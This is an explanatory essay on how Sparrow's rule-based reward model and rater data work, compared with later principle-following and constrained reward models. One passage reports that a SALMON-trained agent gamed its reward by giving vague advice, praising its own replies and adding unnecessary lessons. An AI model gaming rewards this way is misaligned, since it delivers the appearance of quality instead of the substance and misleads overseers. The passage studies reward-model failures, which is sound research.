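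Raters agreed more on some specific rules than on general harm, and less on others. Agreement was low on the rule against microaggressions, for example. That rule is narrower than the general harm rule, but people can still disagree about whether a remark is subtly biased. A rule helps most when it refers to something a reader can point to in the text, such as a threat or a claim to have a body.

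Even the people who wrote the rules sometimes needed to discuss how to apply them. In one conversation, a user asked for help finding a boyfriend and then said they would like someone as kind as Sparrow. Sparrow replied, in part, that it was clearly not male. One author thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it didn't, and the first agreed. A third then noticed that the reply didn't make clear that Sparrow has no gender, so it might have broken a different rule. Glaese and colleagues suspect that subtle cases need this kind of discussion, which raters working alone don't get. They suggest that better instructions, more training or a debate about the reply might improve agreement on the harder rules.

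Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, offer some support for the first of these suggestions. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, who judged whether the same 200 tweets were hateful. One group gave their personal opinion, another received a short definition of hate speech, and the third received detailed guidelines. Agreement, on a scale similar to alpha, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.15 for the short definition and 0.78 for the detailed guidelines. Sparrow's rules are also short, which may limit how much raters can agree without longer guidance.

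High agreement doesn't guarantee correct ratings. Röttger and colleagues point out that detailed guidelines get annotators to apply one belief about what counts as hateful. If the guidelines are wrong, everyone can agree on the wrong answer. Similar raters can also agree because they miss the same problems. When Weidinger and colleagues had people judge attempts to elicit hate speech against particular groups, members of the targeted group found a violation in 50% of cases and other people in 41%. If two similar raters from outside the group agreed perfectly, a developer might never learn that members of the group would have objected. This could have happened with Sparrow's rules on hate and stereotypes, because most of its raters were white.

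When raters in the preference task chose among three replies, they agreed on the best one 67% of the time, excluding ties, with an alpha of 0.44. That falls between the alphas for general harm and for the merged rules, but the tasks are too different for a ranking. The preference raters compared replies in conversations where nobody was trying to provoke the agent, while the rule raters judged often hostile conversations on a five-point scale, later reduced to two values. Two preference raters may also disagree without either being mistaken, because one may want a short answer and the other a thorough one.

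The experiment compares many narrow rules with one broad rule. Both conditions asked about violations, so it doesn't settle whether separate rules give better data than overall preferences. There is good evidence that a specific target helps raters find particular violations. The evidence that specific questions make individual judgements more consistent is weaker, since merging, the frequency of violations and the number of raters could each explain part of the difference.

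Data can be useful even when raters disagree. Glaese and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved although raters often disagreed about which replies were better. Over thousands of examples, errors tend to cancel out if they point in different directions, but not if raters share them. Measuring how often raters agree can't reveal these shared errors.

### The cost to raters

Raters who probe for harmful language spend their working day trying to produce it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this creates risks specific to the job, because red teamers have to play the part of malicious users. Several of Sparrow's raters left comments that described this kind of strain. One felt bad about some of the negative things they had written and wanted the researchers to know that they didn't believe them. The team then changed the instructions to say it understood that raters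 didn't necessarily believe what they wrote.

An ethics committee reviewed the study, and the team paid raters at least the living wage. Raters could skip any task or rule without penalty. After each task that involved a harm rule, they reported whether the language had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. Raters reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) on the probing task and in 13 of 209 (6.2%) on the rating task, where they read other raters' conversations.

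The rate was nearly three times as high for those who only read. One likely reason is that a person probing the agent chooses the topic and can see where the conversation is heading, while a reader comes to it without warning. Raters also read the conversation before deciding whether to skip it, so skipping came too late to spare them. Two raters mentioned skipping a dialogue with sexual content that had made them uncomfortable. Another pointed out that even being offered a task could be upsetting.

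These rates are much lower than the 62.3% that Welbl and colleagues found in a 2021 study of toxic language, which surprised the Sparrow team. They thought mixing harmful and harmless rules, and letting people skip tasks, might have helped, but they didn't test this. The rates may also be low because many raters saw little harmful language. In two pilot studies, 106 of the 120 raters said they had seen none. If the share was similar in the main study, about 62 surveys came from people who had seen some, and 12 bad reports from that group would be nearly one in five.

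The surveys also measured only how people felt right after a task. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that prolonged exposure may cause lasting psychological symptoms and change people's beliefs, and that volunteers and crowdworkers have only the protections organisers choose to provide. People who found the work distressing may also have stopped before filling in many surveys.

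To reduce the harm, the Sparrow team set strict limits on how many examples it would collect for each sensitive rule and how often a rater could see certain kinds of material. It raised a limit only if raters did not report problems. The limits protected raters but left the classifier with the least data on some of the most serious violations. Raters marked a violation in only about 37 ratings for sexual aggression, compared with roughly 1,760 for claims to have feelings or opinions.

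## How does a reward model judge a dialogue against a rule given as text?

Sparrow's rule model learns to predict the raters' judgments. It takes a dialogue $x$ and the text of one rule $y$, and returns a number $r(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule at any point in the dialogue.

### Turning a rating into a one-word answer

Glaese and colleagues built the rule model from Chinchilla, the same language model that Sparrow started from. Their template introduces a conversation between a user and an AI system called Sparrow, then gives the whole dialogue and a question about whether Sparrow followed the rule, which is quoted in full. Because a language model continues text, the template ends with "Answer:". The probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token are its judgement.

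To train the model, the team filled in the template with a dialogue and a rule that a rater had judged, then adjusted the model to make the rater's answer more probable. Suppose a user asked which fund to buy, Sparrow named one, and the rater marked the rule on financial advice as broken. The correct answer is "No". Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer:

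$$L = -\ln P(\text{correct answer})$$

If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, and it falls to about 0.22 if training raises that probability to 0.8. This example includes the standard that the rater applied, unlike a choice between two replies.

The paper defines $r$ as the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. The question in the template is whether Sparrow followed it, so $r$ corresponds to the probability of "No". The team's formula for ranking candidate replies uses the probability of compliance, $1 - r(x,y)$. Using $r$ there instead would favor replies that are more likely to break the rules.

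Each rating covers a whole dialogue, so the labels don't show which reply the rater objected to. If the agent gave legal advice in its second reply and then talked only about the weather, the correct answer is still "No". This could be a problem when the model compares candidates for the next reply, because an old violation may give all of them a bad score.

### Why one model can serve every rule

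A single model shared across all the rules can learn the general task from all the ratings, including how to find the agent's replies and check them against a requirement. It also starts with what Chinchilla learned from ordinary text about words such as "threat" and "lawyer". If each rule had a separate classifier, the one for sexual aggression would have only a few dozen violations to learn from. Training Chinchilla first on a collection of other tasks described by instructions didn't significantly improve its predictions of rule violations.

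Sharing a model also saves computation because the template puts the dialogue before the rule. Chinchilla computes its internal state for each token from only that token and the ones before it, so the dialogue's states are the same whichever rule follows. A program can compute them once and reuse them for every rule.

Suppose a dialogue has 1,500 tokens and each of 23 rules has 30. Processing every pair separately takes

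$$23 \times (1{,}500 + 30) = 35{,}190 \text{ tokens}$$

while sharing the dialogue takes

$$1{,}500 + 23 \times 30 = 2{,}190 \text{ tokens}$$

That is about a sixteenth as many tokens. A twenty-fourth rule would add 30 tokens instead of 1,530. The saving in computation is somewhat smaller, because processing each rule token still uses the stored states of the whole dialogue. If the template put the rule first, the dialogue's states would differ from rule to rule, and the program would have to recompute them for each rule.

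The team saved memory in a similar way. Chinchilla computes its output in 80 successive layers. The team froze the bottom 64 and trained only the top 16, so the rule model, the preference models and the agent could share the frozen layers. Reinforcement learning required five models at once, which would have 400 layers as complete copies but have 144 with one shared base and five separate tops.

### The comparison with a general safety classifier

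Glaese and colleagues compared their rule model with a classifier that, like LaMDA's, gives a single judgment on safety. They used a random 70% of the 538 probing dialogues that had targeted a specific rule for training and the remaining 30%, about 161 dialogues, for testing.

Both classifiers had to predict whether a dialogue was unsafe, meaning that the agent had broken at least one specific rule. The team counted a rule as broken if at least one of its two raters thought so. The general classifier learned the unsafe label directly. The rule model estimated the probability of a violation separately for each rule, and the team used the highest probability as the dialogue's score. For example, if the probabilities were 0.05 for threats, 0.72 for financial advice and 0.10 for stereotypes, the score would be 0.72.

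The team measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | Rule model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 377 dialogues) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half (about 188 dialogues) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule model did better with half the dialogues than the general classifier did with all of them. Needing fewer examples matters most for harmful language, because someone has to write or read each one.

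The detail in the labels is a likely reason for the difference. The general classifier's labels show only that something in a long conversation was unsafe, so it has to learn from a few hundred examples that insults, investment tips and conspiracy theories all count. The rule model's labels show which rule the agent broke, and the text of the rule describes what to look for.

Rater errors also make the general classifier's training labels noisier than the labels for a single rule. If each rater wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently of the others, two raters would give a rule a false label in about 4% of the dialogues that follow it. With twelve rules and 24 answers, about 38% of the dialogues that break no rule would count as unsafe. The test labels have the same weakness, which limits how high either classifier can score.

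The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the rules, because the classifiers also produced their answers differently. The rule model output the word "Yes" or "No", which it could already do from its original training. The general classifier used a linear head, a new final layer that combines the model's internal numbers into one score and has to learn its weights from the safety data alone. Glaese and colleagues say they chose the question format because it performs well with little data. The difference in format could explain much of the rule model's advantage, even though the team tuned both classifiers over the same range of settings.

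A fairer baseline would use the same template to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether Sparrow had broken any rule. If the rule model still scored eight points higher, the advantage would come from the separate rules. Another way to test this would be to keep the separate rules but replace the "Yes" or "No" answer with a linear head that receives the text of each rule.

"Half the data" also means half as many dialogues, not half as much rating work. With twelve rules, 377 dialogues give the rule model more than 4,500 labels, compared with 377 for the general classifier. Both sets of labels came from the same ratings in this experiment, but a developer who wanted only a general classifier could ask raters one question per dialogue and spend the money saved on more dialogues. The rule model therefore makes better use of each dialogue, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes better use of raters'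 time.

The test set was small too. If 64 of its 161 dialogues contained a violation, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the AUC of 0.85 and 0.04 for the AUC of 0.77. The gap of 0.08 is then about 1.6 times its standard error if the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, and about 2.2 times if they have a correlation of 0.5. Researchers usually look for a ratio of about two. The gap on half the data is more secure, at 2.1 to 3 times its standard error, but the team drew that half at random, and a different half might give a different result.

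AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If the rule model doubled every probability below 0.4 and squeezed the rest, in the same order, into the range from 0.8 to 1, its AUC wouldn't change, but a score of 0.3 would become 0.6. Developers who combine the scores of several rules, or who block replies that score above a fixed threshold, also need to know whether a score of 0.3 means the agent broke the rule about 30% of the time.

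### Can it judge a rule it was never trained on?

A developer can type any sentence into the template, but the AUC comparison doesn't test whether the model can judge a new rule without new ratings, because the training and test dialogues were rated for the same rules. A direct test would train the model on all but one of the rules and measure how well it judges dialogues against the one left out. Later researchers have built reward models specifically to follow new instructions, which they usually call "principles" instead of rules.

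In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that takes a user's request, a reply and a list of judging principles, and returns one score. They used a language model instead of paid raters to choose the better of two replies under each principle separately. They recorded how strongly it favoured one reply, and averaged this over both orders of the replies to reduce position bias.

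For each training example, the team sampled several principles and reversed some of them. The principle with the largest score difference between the two replies decided which one counted as better. If a principle about answering directly favours reply A by 1.5 points and one about ethics favours reply B by 0.4, reply A wins. If the team reverses the first principle, so that it favours evasive answers, reply B wins. Because the same reply can win or lose, the reward model can predict the winner only by using the text of the principles.

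Sun and colleagues used this flexibility during reinforcement learning, when their agent found ways to get high scores without giving better answers. It gave vague advice instead of solutions, praised its own replies, and added unnecessary lessons after solving maths problems. The team wrote a new principle against each behaviour and gave it to the same reward model, rather than collecting new human comparisons, which is the usual remedy with an ordinary reward model. They report that this was markedly effective.

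The agent's score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, rose from 6.91 before reinforcement learning to 7.37 after it. This gain is only indirect evidence of how well the reward model applies new principles. The reward model used many principles at once, most of them similar to those in its training, and the team also gave bonuses for length and for the use of several languages, so the higher score doesn't show how accurately the reward model applied any one principle.

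### A test with fifty new principles

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that accuracy. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a reply, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench. A typical principle favours clear, concise language without jargon.

To build the benchmark, the team had ten language models answer the same requests while trying to follow a given principle. Four strong models scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm found the ranking most of them agreed on. Two people then checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 comparisons between two answers.

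RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads a principle, a request and a list of answers. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples that the four strong models had ranked. The training reward penalized serious errors more heavily. If the correct scores for three answers are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

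| Model or variant | Pairs ordered correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, its starting model | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without any principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything trained by imitation instead of reinforcement | 62.3% |

The model improved by more than ten percentage points over its starting point on principles it had not seen in training. The variant without principles still ordered 67.4% of the pairs correctly, probably because a good answer tends to do well under many principles. Seeing the text of the principle therefore added about 14 or 15 points, so the gap between chance (50%) and 81.9% greatly overstates how much the model relied on it.

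*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that gives a judge two replies and a single criterion, tells it to ignore everything else, and allows a tie. On a criterion about repetition, for example, the better-written reply shouldn't win if neither reply repeats itself.

Yu and colleagues trained the imitation variant on the same data, but had it copy the correct evaluations instead of rewarding it for good ones. It did worse than the untrained starting model, which they attribute to memorisation. This is a reason for caution when adding rules to a model like Sparrow's, which also learned from fixed correct answers, and from 23 rules instead of 150. But Sparrow's rule model gave single-word answers, so it may have been less prone to memorisation than a model that copies whole evaluations.

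RABench has two other limitations. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that produced the rankings, and RewardAnything learned from the same four, so both had an advantage over models that judge differently. The human check only partly addresses this, because people approved or rejected rankings that the models had already made. Also, the same people wrote the 50 test principles and the 150 training principles, using the same five categories. A model that can apply a new principle about tone may not be able to apply a new rule about microaggressions.

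Yu and colleagues did try one very different principle, under which a model should refuse harmful requests, rarely refuse safe ones, and reply gently with alternatives when it must refuse. They used RewardAnything with this principle to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 requests. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than before and still refused most unsafe ones, more often offering a constructive alternative. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one principle and one trained model.

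The paper's other main claim, a record 86.4% on RM-Bench, is weaker. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong but more polished one. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 86.4% is an average over samples, while the benchmark's standard score is an average over subject areas. RewardAnything's four published subject scores average 83.1%, just below the 83.9% of the strongest rival in the same table, although that rival is four times as large.

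### A closer successor to the rule model

RewardAnything ranks answers against one another, so it can identify the answer that follows a principle best even if all of them break it. Sparrow's raters instead decided whether a single dialogue broke a rule. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA returned to this kind of judgment with a reward model that takes a request, a reply and a principle, and predicts whether the reply satisfies the principle.

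They got their training data from existing comments. More than 7,000 annotators had reviewed pairs of replies to 40,821 requests, usually in a short paragraph. A language model extracted principles from each comment, marked each principle "yes", "no" or "partially", and quoted the words that supported the mark. A remark that some code needed more explanation might become "includes inline comments: no". The team discarded principles whose supporting words didn't appear in the comment. It also dropped the 13.8% marked "partially", because annotators may not mean the same thing by "partly" or "slightly". Sparrow's developers had similarly dropped ratings of "unsure".

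The strictest filter kept a principle only if the other annotators had mentioned something similar about the same reply. It reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, which contained 1,414 distinct ones. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted answer in 88.9% of cases.

This method produces far more varied standards than Sparrow's 23 rules, and they come from what people chose to mention instead of from a developer's list. But most are much vaguer than Sparrow's rules. Over half are single words, such as "clarity", with no exceptions or definitions, so the model has to decide what counts as clear, much as a rater has to decide what counts as harmful. People who review ordinary replies are also unlikely to mention threats or legal advice unless the replies contain them.

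Wang and colleagues tested their models on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 examples labelled by people rather than language models. They kept an example only if all three annotators agreed and exactly one of the two replies satisfied the principle. Their models were among the best on this test. The test covers seven requirements, including correct information, no repetition and no irrelevant material. The most common words in the training principles include "accuracy" and "relevance", so the test mostly covers standards familiar from training. Because the replies are compared in pairs, a model can also succeed by ranking the better reply higher, even if its threshold between "yes" and "no" is wrong.

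These results suggest that a developer adding a rule to Sparrow might get useful first judgements from the existing model, especially if the new rule resembles an old one. They don't justify skipping human ratings. A few hundred ratings for the new rule would show whether the model applies it correctly, and would supply training data if it doesn't.

### When the model writes the principles too

A developer can also let the reward model choose the standards. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a model from the AI company DeepSeek. The model reads a request and the candidate replies, writes principles for judging them, critiques each reply against those principles, and scores it from 1 to 10. In training, it earned a reward of 1 if it gave the best reply the highest score and −1 if it didn't, with no separate reward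 for writing good principles.

Writing principles helped the 27-billion-parameter version slightly. It averaged 69.9% on a group of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write principles and 68.6% for a conventional reward model built from the same base and trained on compatible data. Running the model 32 times on each question, with different principles each time, and adding up the scores raised its average to 71.0%, or to 72.8% when a second model picked out the more reliable judgements.

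An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much the choice of principles matters. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. It scored 77.8% when the team kept only the principles that led to correct judgements. This last figure overstates how well the method works, because the team used the right answers to choose the principles. For Google's smaller Gemma-2-27B, the corresponding scores were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%.

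Without special training, a model can judge much worse when it uses criteria it wrote itself. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to pick the best of four replies on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Its average score fell from 55.8% to 46.1% when it was given its own criteria. On safety questions, its score fell from 71.3% to 33.6%, where guessing would give 25%. One possible reason is that criteria such as "complete" and "detailed", which suit most requests, favour the most harmful answer to a dangerous one. On questions about following precise instructions, its score rose from 26.7% to 32.2%, perhaps because such requests already contain the criteria and the model only has to list them.

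Wang and colleagues object that users of a model like DeepSeek-GRM can't specify their own principles. Such a model lacks the main attraction of Sparrow's method, that people can read the rules, argue about them and change them before training. *AdaPRA* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving its reward model a list of criteria for judging the multi-step work of data-science agents and letting it revise the list as it goes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that criteria written by a model can be incomplete or misleading, and recommends evaluating them as well as the answers. If a model writes new principles for every question, people have to check a new list each time, whereas they had to check Sparrow's 23 rules only once.

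## How are the rule scores combined to train the agent, and did it behave better?

Sparrow's rule model gives a probability for each of the 23 rules, and its preference model gives a score for how much raters would like the reply. Glaese and colleagues combined these 24 numbers into a single score, with one formula for picking replies during a conversation and another for reinforcement learning. With either formula, one serious violation can have a surprisingly small effect on that score.

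### Choosing among eight replies

At each turn, Sparrow writes eight candidate replies, four that use a Google search and four that don't. The reward models score all eight, and the user sees only the best one. This procedure, called reranking, changes what users see without any further training. The score is

$$S = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + e^{\bar{R}}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

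Here $R$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{R}$ is an average preference score, $n$ is the number of rules, and $p_i$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$.

The first part uses the formula that predicts a rater's choice between two replies to compare the reply with an average one. It equals 0.5 for a reply of average appeal and approaches 1 for a reply that raters would nearly always choose. The second part is the geometric mean of the $n$ rule probabilities, which is the $n$th root of their product.

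Suppose a reply contains a threat, so that one rule scores 0.05 while the other 22 score 0.95. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{22 \times 0.95 + 0.05}{23} \approx 0.91$$

and the geometric mean is

$$\left(0.95^{22} \times 0.05\right)^{1/23} \approx 0.84$$

A reply that scores 0.95 on every rule has an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 0.95. The geometric mean therefore penalises the threat more than the arithmetic mean does, but 0.84 is still a high score for a reply that almost certainly threatens someone. The minimum for the threatening reply is 0.05.

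The geometric mean also rises more when a low score improves than when a high score improves by the same amount. Raising one rule's score from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the geometric mean by about 3%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it by about 0.2%. The arithmetic mean goes up by the same amount in both cases.

Each additional rule makes the threat count for even less in the combined score. In the table below, the threatening reply scores 0.05 on one rule and 0.95 on all the others. The competing reply has average appeal and scores 0.95 on every rule. The last column shows how often raters would have to prefer the threatening reply to an average one for it to win under Sparrow's formula.

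| Number of rules | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Preference needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 23 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 51% |

With 23 rules, the threatening reply only has to be slightly more appealing than average. The $n$th root causes this problem. Without it, the threat would divide the reply's score by 19, however many rules there were, and no amount of appeal could make up the difference against this rival.

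*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to use something like the plain product. Its method subtracts a reference value from each reward score, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and takes the logarithm. The sum of these logarithms corresponds to the probability that a reply is good in every respect measured. Sparrow's preference term has this form, apart from the logarithm. Without the root, Sparrow's score would therefore roughly estimate the probability that a reply is better than average and follows all the rules.

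In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformation worked substantially better than adding up the raw scores. But those experiments combined two broad goals, while Sparrow has 23 partly overlapping rules. A threat may also count as hateful and as generally harmful, so simply multiplying the rule scores would penalise the same sentence three times.

This overlap makes dilution less severe. If the threat brings three of the 23 scores down to 0.05, the geometric mean falls to 0.65, and the reply would win only if raters preferred it to an average one 73% of the time. Violations that only one rule covers, such as legal advice, don't get this extra penalty.

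A developer could replace the mean with the minimum. Glaese and colleagues did something equivalent when they compared the rule model with a general safety classifier, scoring each dialogue by its highest violation probability. With the minimum, other scores don't dilute a low one, but the result depends on a single judgement, which may be wrong. Suppose the rule model mistakenly gives 1% of compliant replies a very low score on any given rule, and its mistakes on different rules are independent. With 23 rules, about 21% of compliant replies would get at least one such score, and with 100 rules, about 63%. The minimum also doesn't distinguish a reply that breaks one rule from one that breaks five just as clearly.

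### The reward during training

For reinforcement learning, the team added the scores instead of multiplying them:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \tilde{R} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{p}_i - (aT + bF)$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the normalised preference score and $\tilde{p}_i$ is the normalised score on rule $i$. $T$ is the length of the reply, and $F$ is 1 if the reply breaks the required format and 0 if it doesn't. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the size of the length and format penalties. The length penalty matters because an agent can often please raters, or score higher with a reward model trained on their choices, by writing more.

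Normalising puts scores on a common scale, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Without it, the score that varied most would dominate the sum. The 23 rule scores enter the sum as a single average, so each rule counts 1/23 as much as the preference score.

Normalising can partly offset the dilution. Suppose scores on the threat rule average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threatening reply that scores 0.05 is nine standard deviations below the mean, which takes $9/23 \approx 0.39$ off the reward. For a rule that the agent breaks more often, the mean might be 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.3, and the same score would take off only 0.09. If each rule has its own mean and standard deviation, as in this example, violations of rarely broken rules reduce the reward most. That may suit threats, but the penalty is larger because threats are rare, not because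 anyone judged them worse. In either case, a preference score half a standard deviation higher would more than make up the loss.

### Who sets the weights?

An equal average gives more weight to topics that are divided into more rules. Sparrow has seven rules on misinformation and two on stereotypes, so misinformation accounts for about 30% of the rule average and stereotypes for about 9%. Splitting the medical-advice rule into two would double its influence, even if the two new rules together forbade exactly what the old one did.

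Explicit weights would make these priorities visible. If the threat rule counted five times as much as each of the others, the geometric mean for the threatening reply would fall from 0.84 to 0.55, and the reply would win only if raters preferred it to an average reply at least 86% of the time. Separate labels let a developer change the weights without collecting new ratings, because the existing ratings show which rule each reply broke. The developer can change the weights in the reranking formula immediately, but changing them in the training reward means training the agent again. If raters had given only an overall verdict, a developer who wanted more weight on threats would have to ask them about threats.

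Someone still has to choose the weights. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI later fitted theirs to example replies of known quality. Another approach is to let the weights depend on the conversation. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a reward model called ArmoRM that does this. It first rates a reply on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small network called a gating layer then reads the user's prompt and assigns each quality a weight. The weights can't be negative and always add up to 1:

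$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the weight of quality $i$ for prompt $x$, and $r'_i$ is the reply's rating on that quality after a correction for length. Most of the ratings rose with the length of the reply, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity. Sparrow's length penalty is cruder because it isn't based on how much length has inflated the scores.

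Weights that depend on the prompt could largely solve the dilution problem. If a user describes chest pain and the gating layer gives the medical-advice rule a weight of 0.6, a reply that scores 0.05 on that rule and 0.95 on the others has a weighted mean of 0.41 instead of 0.91. This approach is risky because the gating layer takes only the prompt as input. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that safety matters less when a user wants help with maths. But if the reply to an algebra question contained an insult, the insult would count for little, because the gating layer had set its weights for algebra.

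ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. A conventional reward model of the same size, which supplied ArmoRM's starting parameters, scored 83.6. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 65.1 to 76.8, while the score on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM also learned from additional data, and the comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so it's unclear how much the gating layer contributed.

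A more basic drawback of the gating layer is that Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it to predict which of two replies people had preferred overall. If those people tended to overlook medical advice in a warm and fluent reply, the gating layer would learn to give the medical-advice rating a low weight. Researchers could still inspect the separate ratings, but the weights would reflect the same unexplained choices that separate rules were meant to replace.

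Priorities can also change during a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that writes new criteria and weights at every turn of a conversation with a distressed user. It divides the weights among understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. Acknowledgement might get the most weight early on, and practical help might get more once the user asks what to do next.

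The team replaced the original reward in MICA, an existing training method, with this one. On a test of empathy called EMPA, the score rose from 28.1 to 81.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only from 25.4 to 36.7 with GPT-5.5. Scores improved with all three judges in the study, but by very different amounts. The new reward changed the criteria as well as the weights, so the weights alone may explain little of the improvement. The reward also concerns the quality of emotional support, unlike a ban on threats, which shouldn't become less important halfway through a conversation.

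### A limit on harm

When the scores for helpfulness and rule-following are added together, an appealing enough reply can make up for a violation. A constraint instead sets a limit on harm and lets the agent pursue helpfulness only within that limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University applied this idea to a language model in *Safe RLHF* (2023).

Their crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked answers to the same question by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

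Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. The team found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so it constrained the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and answers, and $d$ is a setting that makes the limit stricter as it increases.

Because one kind of harm is enough to make an answer unsafe, this removes dilution across categories, but not across answers. Suppose 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −1 and the other five have a cost of 10. The average is −0.45, which meets the limit if $d$ is 0, even though five answers are very harmful. Setting $d$ to 0.5 would rule out this mix, but more harmless answers could still offset the five harmful ones.

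To enforce the limit, the team trained the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is safely below it. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $d$ at 0, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1. If too many harmful answers push $\lambda$ up to 2, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2, so training now favours the refusal. When harmful answers have become rare, $\lambda$ can fall again, which keeps the model from becoming needlessly cautious.

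After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's own test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to crowdworkers. The model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness in human comparisons. Between rounds, the researchers collected new prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so some of the improvement probably comes from better data.

Dai and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by training other models with the weight fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjustable weight. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight can often strike the same balance as a constraint, and the team tried no values between 2 and 5. In practice, the adjustable weight removes the need to search for the right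 value.

They also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, an approach they attribute to the Sparrow paper, and it improved harmlessness much less. A classifier learns which answers are unsafe. The cost model also learned from rankings, so it could distinguish the worse of two unsafe answers and steer the policy away from it. Sparrow's developers may have lost similar information when they reduced their five-point scale to "break" and "follow". But this wasn't a test of Sparrow's method, because the classifier judged safety in general and wasn't given the text of any rule.

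*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit, and proposes a method with a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes each answer. A developer could therefore adjust the limit without retraining, much as Sparrow's developers could change their reranking formula.

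For Sparrow, the closest equivalent would be a separate limit for each rule. In theory, constrained reinforcement learning allows any number of constraints, each with its own threshold and multiplier. A developer could then tolerate occasional repetition but almost no threats. Dai and colleagues used only one constraint and left further categories to future work, so their results don't show whether training would remain stable with 23 constraints. Some limits might also be impossible to meet together if the rules conflict.

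### Training Sparrow

Sparrow could learn to follow the rules only if its training included conversations that might lead it to break them. If every user asked about the weather, nearly all its replies would follow the rules, and the rule scores would hardly differ between good replies and bad ones. The team therefore mixed several kinds of conversation. Some began with ordinary questions, including ones from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Others came from raters' earlier attempts to make the agent break a rule. A language model wrote additional provocative questions, adding more variety than the raters had time to produce.

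The agent also trained on self-play, in which one model wrote both the user's turns and Sparrow's, adding each new turn to the context for the next. This produced long conversations that nobody had to write and that reflected the agent's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning on these conversations used the reward formula above and the usual KL penalty.

### Did Sparrow break fewer rules?

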